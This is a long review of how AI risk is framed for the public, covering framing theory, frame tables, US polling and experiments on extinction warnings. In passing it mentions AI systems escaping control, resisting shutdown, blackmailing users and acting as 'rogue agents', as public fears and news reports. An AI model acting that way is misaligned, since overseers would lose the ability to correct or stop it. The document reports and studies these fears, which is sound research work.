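# How AI safety risks are framed for the public, and how well the frames fit national values

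## What is a frame, and what makes one fit a culture?

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or systems acting against their developers' intentions. Researchers, campaign groups, companies and politicians all try to interest the public in AI safety, but they stress different things. Some warn of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Others emphasize proximate harms, which are already happening or close at hand, such as job loss or a chatbot's effect on a child. Other campaigns focus on the power of a few companies, or on whether a country should run its public services on another country's technology.

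Each of these is a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who or what causes it, why it is wrong and what people should do about it. The best-known early account is a 1974 book by the sociologist Erving Goffman, which describes frames as the schemes people use to locate and label events in their own lives. Much of the later research concerns war, abortion and nuclear weapons. A good deal of it holds that a frame succeeds when it fits what an audience already believes and values, which is plausible but harder to test than it looks.

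### The parts of a frame

The usual starting point is *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a short article by the American communication scholar Robert Entman. He described framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes one interpretation. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things, and a text may leave some out. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

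What a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman noted that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation was outside the frame. Journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, so few people took it up, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it.

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things. One is equivalence framing, which puts the same facts in different words. The classic example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. In the first version, Program A saves 200 people for certain, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The second version describes the same programs in terms of deaths.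 Under Program A, 400 people die for certain, while under Program B there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Entman reports that 72 percent of people chose the certain option in the first version, but only 22 percent did in the second.

Emphasis frames differ in which considerations they stress. Entman cites American survey research on AIDS, in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question emphasized public health. Liberty and public health are separate considerations, and a person can reasonably care about both.

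Nearly all messages about AI are emphasis frames. An equivalence frame would describe the same risk as either "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" or "a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe", and campaigners seldom argue over that sort of choice. Warnings about extinction and layoffs describe different possible events, with different evidence behind them. The disease problem is therefore a poor guide to how large framing effects on AI will be. A person who changes her mind after hearing an emphasis frame may also have learned something, unlike a person who reverses her choice between two descriptions of the same gamble.

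### Why some frames resonate

Resonance is the degree to which an audience finds a frame believable and relevant to its own life. The fullest account of it comes from the study of social movements. Benford and Snow (2000) reviewed that literature in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* and divided framing into three tasks for activists: giving a diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), a remedy, and a reason to act. Entman's four functions don't include a reason to act, which a movement needs but a newspaper can do without.

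The tasks can interfere with each other. In the American campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s, peace groups agreed on the danger but disagreed about whether its cause was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. The same activists gave people four kinds of reason to join: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action would work, and action was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they themselves believed that action would work. According to Benford and Snow, they dealt with this by emphasising duty. Anyone who warns the public about extinction from AI faces much the same difficulty.

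In this account, a frame's resonance depends on its credibility and its relevance to the audience. A frame is more credible when the group's claims agree with one another and with its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, which limited its wider support. Real-world evidence also adds credibility. Chinese students in 1989 could point to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as a sign that reform was possible in China too. The speaker's standing matters as well, so the disarmament movement had former members of the defence establishment, including an admiral, speak for it.

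A frame's relevance depends first on how central its values are to the listener's life. It also depends on how well the frame fits the listener's experience. Feminist arguments for paid work did badly in the Czech Republic after 1989, because many women had lived under a communist state that pushed them into jobs and left them with the housework as well. Finally, relevance depends on how well the frame fits the culture's own stories, which Benford and Snow call narrative fidelity. The Chinese students drew on traditional tales of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community, partly to blunt the official charge that they were counter-revolutionaries. That charge was a counter-frame, a rival presentation of the issue meant to weaken the students' frame.

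The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Benford and Snow proposed most of them as hypotheses, and observed that few studies look at framing attempts that failed. Fit with experience probably has the best direct support. *What Strikes the Responsive Chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) used surveys of more than 5,000 people at 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to compare protesters' reasons for coming with the frames of the organisations involved. Frames that appealed to everyday experience appeared among the protesters' reasons more than abstract or technical ones did. However, everyone in the sample had already decided to march, so the result does not show what would have moved the people who stayed at home.

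### How a frame travels

A frame's fit with a culture also affects how far it gets before most people hear it. Entman calls the fit between a frame and the beliefs and values already common in a society "cultural congruence". The concept is central to the model in *Cascading Activation* (Entman, 2003), which he applied to the White House's account of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In the model, the president and his officials first offer an interpretation of an event. Other elites in Washington, such as members of Congress, then repeat, amend or dispute it. Journalists take their material from these elites, though the administration can also reach journalists directly, as Sparrow (2004) pointed out in a review of Entman's *Projections of Power*. News reports then carry some version of the interpretation to the public. Reactions can also move back up from the public through the media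 to officials, but with more difficulty, which is why the model is pictured as a waterfall.

The "activation" in the name refers to how a message, at each step, calls up ideas that people already associate with one another. If a frame is congruent with the culture, those associations are already in place, and the frame passes from level to level with little effort or argument. An incongruent frame tends to stop early, because officials and journalists find it implausible or offensive and do not pass it on. Ambiguous events fall between these cases. The culture has either no ready interpretation of them or several, so the outcome depends on who has power and on how hard and how skilfully they promote their frame.

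The My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians in 1968, illustrates the model. *American atrocity revisited* compares the Nixon administration's statements with those of congressional Democrats and with press coverage. The administration played down the severity of the killings, blamed low-ranking soldiers and reaffirmed the nation's good character. Democrats objected forcefully and consistently, but the press largely echoed the administration. The study attributes this to cultural resonance, since Americans did not readily accept a story that called their core values into question. That may be right, but the frame that flattered the nation was also the president's, so the case cannot show how much of the frame's success was due to culture rather than presidential power.

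Opposition that reaches the public has some effect. In an experiment by Rowling, Sheets and Jones (2013), respondents were more critical when frames about American drone strikes were contested. Social media have also given audiences ways to challenge politicians and journalists that hardly existed when Entman wrote, a change that *Cascading activation revisited* discusses.

The model needs some adjustment to apply to AI. In foreign policy, the government has most of the information and speaks first. In AI, companies often do both, and some of their executives have warned of catastrophe, so frames don't flow down from a single source. AI is also new enough to count as ambiguous in Entman's sense. People can compare it to industrial machinery, nuclear weapons, social media or science fiction, and each comparison brings different associations.

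### The price of fitting in

The sociologist Myra Marx Ferree argued that not every campaigner should want a frame that fits the culture. She based this on a comparison of abortion debates in the United States and Germany. *Resonance and Radicalism* (Ferree, 2003) drew on 2,618 articles published between 1970 and 1994 in four newspapers, two in each country, as well as interviews with campaign organisations and the record of a German parliamentary debate.

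In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court based abortion rights on individual privacy, which kept the state out of the decision in early pregnancy. The West German constitutional court ruled in 1975 that the state had a duty to protect the fetus as a human life, but accepted that requiring a woman to continue a pregnancy could be intolerable in cases of hardship. Ferree calls such settled, official ways of thinking a "discursive opportunity structure". They make some arguments politically easier to accept than others.

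Feminists in the United States and Germany could make the same two arguments, that a woman has the right to choose without interference and that women need protection from exploitation and hardship. American feminists who spoke of choice entered the mainstream of the press, while the protection argument was marginal. In Germany, the reverse was true.

Ferree therefore treats resonance as a relation between a frame and its setting, and calls a frame radical when it contradicts the setting's terms. A movement may choose to keep a radical frame and accept less resonance. It will probably lose short-term influence over policy, and it may be easier for opponents to attack. But a resonant frame leaves people out. An argument from privacy gives a poor woman no claim on public money for an abortion, which is roughly what the Supreme Court said in *Maher v. Roe* in 1977. Speakers who keep the radical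 frame hope to change the terms of debate in the long run. Those terms do change, as they did when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022 and the privacy argument lost the legal footing that had made it convenient.

Ferree's comparison also bears on the main weakness in arguments about resonance. Researchers often take a movement that succeeded, find something in the national culture that its frame resembles, and conclude that the resemblance explains the success. If the movement had failed, they could have found a mismatch just as easily. As Ferree put it, "any idea that gains ground becomes defined as having been culturally resonant". Fit can't explain a frame's success if that success is the only evidence of fit. Frames also sometimes succeed for other reasons. One study in Benford and Snow's review concluded that the American civil rights movement settled on its "rights" frame because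 of who controlled funding, whom political elites listened to and whom those elites repressed.

Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring a frame's fit before looking at its success, or at least separately from it. Ferree used court decisions, which anyone can read without knowing which activists later got into the newspapers. This is an improvement, although two countries make a small sample and they differ in much besides their constitutional law. With individuals, researchers can find out how people already think about an issue and then test whose attitudes a message changes. Shen (2004), in *Effects of News Frames and Schemas on Individuals' Issue Interpretations and Attitudes*, did this in an experiment on two political issues, with some messages built around values and others around consequences. Participants changed their attitudes more when the message matched how they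 already thought about the issue. A match could have failed to produce this change, so the result is some evidence that fit matters.

A good test for AI would combine the two approaches. Researchers would identify a country's values from its existing law, or from a survey that never mentions AI, write down in advance which message should do best there, and show the messages to randomly chosen groups. The closest existing tests are of moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the values of people who would usually oppose it.

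### One fact in six frames

Suppose firms train AI systems they cannot fully control. This fact can be presented as different kinds of problem. The table gives six ways of presenting it, each with its own cause and remedy.

| Frame | The problem | The cause | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A system more capable than people could escape control and kill everyone | Developers pursue superhuman ability without knowing how to make it safe | An international halt, or strict limits on the most capable systems |
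| Jobs | Employers hand work to systems whose effects on wages and employment nobody is steering | Firms want lower labour costs, and workers have no say | Notice of layoffs, retraining, bargaining rights over new technology |
| Children | A chatbot that its maker cannot reliably steer talks to a child alone at night | Companies release products before testing them on the young | Age limits, safety tests before release, liability for harm |
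| Corporate power | A few firms impose a risk on everyone without asking | Concentrated wealth and weak law | Licences, outside audits, antitrust action |
| National rivalry | A hostile state could be first to build the most powerful systems | The rival's ambition, and hesitation at home | Faster development at home, controls on exports to the rival |
| Sovereignty | Hospitals and ministries depend on foreign systems that the country can neither inspect nor correct | Underinvestment, and reliance on foreign firms | Domestic or shared computing capacity, a regulator with real powers |

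*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction, identifies the problem as misaligned superintelligence and calls for a coordinated international response to halt or strictly regulate development. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present-day harms, starts from the communities that technology has injured and defends the right to refuse a harmful system outright. The investor Marc Andreessen counters both frames by presenting stagnation as the danger, regulators as its cause and more technology as the remedy. One text per camp is a weak basis for generalising, but the comparison shows that the choice of problem strongly influences the choice of policy.

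The frames in the table do not support a single set of policies. In the rivalry frame (often called the race frame), the AI company is a national champion rather than the culprit, and the remedy is to go faster, which is the opposite of the remedy in the extinction frame. The sovereignty frame can also lead a country to build more AI. Frames about children and jobs raise no such conflict, but their remedies may not change the original fact. An age limit on chatbots, for example, does nothing about a system that resists being switched off. Ferree's trade-off applies here too, because a campaigner who picks the frame that best fits the culture can win a law that does not address the danger she had in mind.

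Some campaigners combine several frames instead of choosing one. Two German sociologists whose work Benford and Snow discuss proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, as long as people see a plausible connection between the problems. It is an empirical question whether ordinary people see such a connection between the risks chatbots pose to teenagers and the risk of human extinction.

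### What a frame can change, and how to find out

Advocates often say that a message "works" without saying which effect they mean, and a frame can have at least four. It can change belief, such as whether a person thinks loss of control (AI systems acting against human intentions, with people unable to stop or correct them) could really happen. It can change salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. It can change support for a policy, such as mandatory testing. It can also change action, such as voting, donating or writing to a legislator. Movement scholars have long distinguished winning agreement from getting people to act, which Benford and Snow call "moving people from the balcony to the barricades". A person can believe that AI might end the world and tell a pollster that she is very worried, yet never think about it when she votes.

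A poll shows how many people hold a view at a given time. Pollsters can measure salience by asking people to name the country's most important problems or to rank AI against housing and health care. Asking only how worried people are about AI does not measure salience, because the question itself draws their attention to AI. Polls cannot show that a message caused an opinion. The wording of a poll question is also a frame, and a campaign that commissions its own polling can publish the result from the most favorable wording. Entman imagined an issue that wins 40, 50 or 60 percent approval depending on how it is presented, and doubted that anyone could say which figure was the public's real opinion.

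Survey experiments are well suited to testing how a message affects people's beliefs and support for policies. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different message or none, and compare their later answers. A difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the message. Participants usually read one text once, see no opposing reply, and answer immediately. Outside the survey, they will encounter counter-frames and forget things, so the effects may well be smaller. These experiments can measure action only if researchers include something for participants to do, such as signing a petition or donating money.

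Campaign groups and consultants also use two methods from market research. In a MaxDiff test, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages, which produces a ranking. This helps a campaign choose one slogan from ten. But because the ranking is relative, the top message may only be the best of a weak set, and people may find it compelling because they already agreed with it. In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider as they watch a speech or an advertisement, which records how they react to each sentence. Those reactions reveal little about what they will think a week later. Without a comparison group, neither method can show that a message changed anyone's beliefs, policy support or behaviour, even if it scores highly.

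## What does the public already believe about AI risk?

By late 2026, Americans who worried about AI far outnumbered those who welcomed it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

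Roser was right to leave out polls that anyone can sign up for. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, which the Social Science Research Council summarized, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to be excited about AI products, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

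### How wording moves the answer

Pollsters have asked about the end of humanity in several ways, and the share of people who fear or expect it ranges from 17 to 73 percent. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lowest comes from a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Two Reuters/Ipsos polls fall in between, and Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports the earlier one. The Politico rows are cumulative, so each also includes everyone who gave a more alarmed answer.

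| What people were asked about | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned (38% very) |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, voters | 62% |
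| "AI could risk the future of humankind" | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, 4,446 adults | 58% |
| AI poses at least a significant risk of destroying humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 37% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 17% |

Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than probability, and hedged its question with "could" and "potentially". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned about it. Roser takes the 73 percent to be the share of Americans who believe there is a risk, which is fair only if any chance above zero counts as a risk. A campaigner can cite a real poll to say that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival, and so can a skeptic who says that only one in six expects the worst.

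The answers near 60 percent may not express a considered view of extinction. The campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", with examples including biological weapons and the blackmail of users (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). This is a much weaker claim than human extinction, so far more people should accept it, but only 63 percent said yes. Many respondents are probably reporting a general feeling about AI, whichever danger the pollster names.

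Answers to questions about the pace of AI depend just as much on wording. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". People can answer "too fast" without supporting any particular remedy. When Politico's pollsters asked whether to pause development, 48 percent were in favor, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Support for a halt therefore looks considerably larger when the only alternative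 is to continue as before.

Some poll questions are hard to disagree with. In December 2025, Fox News found that about 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters preferred careful AI development to rapid development. Few people would favor carelessness, so the result shows little about what voters would give up for safety.

People also differ over what they think is dangerous. Quinnipiac asked whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 percent chose humans while 33 percent chose AI agents. Respondents had to pick one, and many of the 52 percent may fear both. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which 61 percent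 thought humans would keep little or no control over an AI smarter than people at nearly everything.

Loss of control is less prominent when people describe AI's risks in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and asked why AI was unsafe. The main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. The last reason could include AI systems escaping their developers' control, but it could equally mean that companies aren't held accountable.

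### Why worried people may not put AI first

Chapman University's yearly fear survey shows how much a pollster's choice of questions can affect the apparent salience of AI. In April 2026 its researchers asked 1,221 adults about AI for the first time, and two AI fears entered the top ten. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9 percent feared AI's effect on politics, which ranked third behind corrupt officials (61.1 percent) and a world war (58 percent). Its effect on the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7 percent. People may have had these fears for years, but the fears could not appear in the ranking until the researchers asked about them.

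Ratings of importance have a similar weakness, because respondents don't have to give up one goal for another. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and majorities also said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

Opinions about data centers, the large buildings that house the computers for AI, better show what comes to mind unprompted. Data centers became an issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed having one built in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent utility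 bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports a much higher figure for bills from Quinnipiac's March poll, where 72 percent cited electricity costs. Part of the gap is probably because Quinnipiac suggested reasons to people, while the August survey let them supply their own.

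CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centers, a lively local issue, were a major factor for more than half of voters but not their most important issue. Warning people about a future superintelligence is harder, since there is no building site for them to object to.

One reason for the gap is that people expect harm to fall on somebody else. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* notes that more people worry about AI's effect on overall employment than about their own livelihoods. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70 percent expected fewer jobs in general, but 30 percent feared for their own, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

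In 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to get the public engaged with AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), says that people saw AI making their lives worse in personal ways, such as eroding relationships, and concludes that the public is ready to mobilize. A group with Seismic's purpose would hope to find this, and people who say in a survey that they are ready to act may well not do so.

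Seismic's staff were less hopeful about messages built on existential risk in a later paper with two other organizations, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In it, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced sustained mobilization. They name three barriers: people avoid thinking about death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they can't relate an extinction story to their own lives. Each could plausibly explain why someone who agrees that AI might kill everyone still doesn't act, but the fact that concern and inaction occur together does not show which of them is at work.

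People may also feel they can do nothing about the risk. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press about its poll, imagined driverless trucks running day and night on his highway and brought up *The Terminator*. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The anti-nuclear activists in Benford and Snow's review had similar doubts.

### Who worries more

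Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 more Democrats (56 percent) than Republicans (49 percent) felt this way.

The size of the current gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. In Politico's poll, which sorted people by their 2024 vote, 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right supported a pause. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The gap was similar in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns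 are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious. President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development, so a question about pace is partly a question about whether he is right, which may explain some of the gap on policy. It is less clear why Republicans also rate the risks as less serious, unless they take their view of the danger from him too.

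Young adults used to be less concerned about AI than older adults, but recent surveys no longer show this. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that group had been. That put them level with people in their thirties and forties and those over 65. On the AP-NORC question about speed, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

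Views on whether AI is good for people vary with gender, income and education. In one Fox News poll, men were more positive than women, and voters in households earning $50,000 or more were more positive than poorer voters. College graduates were 10 points more likely than other voters to call AI good for society and 15 points more likely to call it good for their current job. In April 2026, Fox News found that 60 percent of women without a degree had an unfavorable view of AI.

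These differences nearly disappear on the question of job loss. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) covers a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, in which 53 percent feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. That share varied little by age, gender or education, but Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 61 percent to 47 percent.

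### What has moved since 2023

The share of Americans who think AI could be catastrophic has hardly changed in three years. In May 2023, 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Later polls put the share at 58 percent in August 2025 and 62 percent in October 2026. The four-point rise may not reflect a change in opinion, because the wording varied and the latest poll covered voters while the other two covered all adults. Before the October poll, current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, reports of rogue AI agents had been in the news, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace.

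Other beliefs did shift over the same period, though at a different time. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Quinnipiac repeated the question about daily life in September, after the warnings about rogue agents, and 53 percent expected more harm than good. This is the cleanest comparison available because the pollster and question were the same. It suggests that the summer's news did little to change a belief that had shifted considerably the year before. But a rogue agent in a company's computers has no obvious bearing on daily life, so the question could have missed a change in people's views about catastrophe.

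Pew's surveys show the same pattern over a longer period. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reprints Pew's yearly figures for "more concerned than excited": 37 percent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. The one large jump followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, when millions of people first used a capable chatbot.

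Sources conflict on whether public concern about losing control of AI has fallen. A forum post says Seismic found that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, whereas the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues describes it as steady at close to 60 percent. A single survey taken in 2025 cannot measure a two-year fall, so the first claim must depend on an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question. A fall that large also fits poorly with Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), in which 67 percent of adults said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The steady figure is more believable, but the conflict is unresolved, and neither figure is reliable evidence of a trend.

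An unchanged total can hide shifts in opinion. Pew's overall figure was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, but the difference between the parties swung by about 22 points, roughly because Democrats became more worried and Republicans less so. A question with "could" in it also misses changes in intensity, since a person who goes from thinking catastrophe possible to thinking it likely gives the same answer both times. YouGov reported in its September 2026 headline that concern was rising quickly, which could be true even if the 62 percent never changes.

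The stable figure is weak evidence that warnings fail, because it might have fallen without them as people got used to AI. It is better evidence that a campaign has limited room to increase the number of people who think a catastrophe is possible. In August 2025, only 20 percent of adults rejected the idea outright, and about as many were undecided.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who perceived more risk from AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. Trust in government also predicted support for both. Because the survey measured opinion at a single point in time, it cannot show that making people more afraid of AI would make them more willing to regulate it.

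## Do warnings of extinction change what people believe?

Since December 2022, researchers have run at least half a dozen studies in which people read or watched something alarming about AI and then answered questions about it. Participants nearly always came away more worried, but most of the increases were modest. None of the studies reports questioning the same people again weeks later.

### Tests without a comparison group

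*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports the earliest test, run within weeks of ChatGPT's launch by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. Its researcher, Alexia Georgiadis, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, using a news article or a video in each survey. Before and after seeing it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. They also listed three events that could end humanity, and on average 40 percent of participants moved AI up the list or added it afterward.

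The group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023, using seven media items, and published the results in *AI X-risk in the News*. Concern, on a scale of 0 to 10, rose by between 0.7 points (after a Fox News video) and 1.5 points (after items from The Economist and CNN). The largest rise in the extinction estimate, 11 points, followed a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone.

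Neither study had a control group, so both are weak evidence. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when they list possible causes of extinction, whether or not the video convinced them. The answers people gave before they saw anything may be more informative. In December 2022, 6.9 percent listed AI as a possible cause, and four months later, after ChatGPT had become famous, 12.3 percent did. Even this comparison is rough, since the first sample included Dutch people and the second did not.

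In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used the same design at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the argument, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

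The audience was unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about the risk and already put it at about 50 percent, while the average answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 16.2 percent. Specialists may also have more to object to. One participant in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, compared the forecast in a reading to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from Moore's law.

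### Tests with a control group

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran by far the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of these, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject rather than tone.

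The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests run.

This is a change in belief, but perhaps not the one campaigners most want. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone can think AI capable of ending the world without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they later asked about each separately. The text of their article gives no coefficient for the effect of the extinction headlines on the perceived likelihood of catastrophe. Participants also rated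 the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is odd if they took the existential harms literally.

The tone of a warning makes some difference. Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles described how future AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article focused on danger raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

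The results for policy were more mixed. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Feeling afraid, believing that regulation would work, and finding the article credible all made people more likely to support regulation, but readers found the fearful article less credible. However, the fearful article was the most persuasive in favor of a six-month pause in AI development.

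Johanna asks readers to treat these results with caution, because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

A longer text about everyday harms seems to have a larger effect, at least on general attitudes to AI. In a May 2024 study of more than 3,000 people, an American research team gave some participants a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others a matching article on its risks, and a control group only a brief definition of AI. The articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the study mainly tested the effect of warnings about everyday harms.

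On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. The article on benefits raised them by only 0.40 and 0.24. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the article on risks and did not fall after the one on benefits. The team dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers were therefore probably more attentive than the control group, which may have inflated the effects. The paper gives the same numbers for support for developing AI as it does for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One set may be a copying error, so the figures for support are less certain than the others.

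Very short warnings seem to have little effect. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), some participants read a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

Some campaigners hope to make the danger easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes an experiment that Tabi Ward led in 2023 for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person read a short story about one risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. The story either followed a single victim or described the problem with statistics. Concern rose after both versions, but it rose more after the single-victim stories, which readers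 found more vivid.

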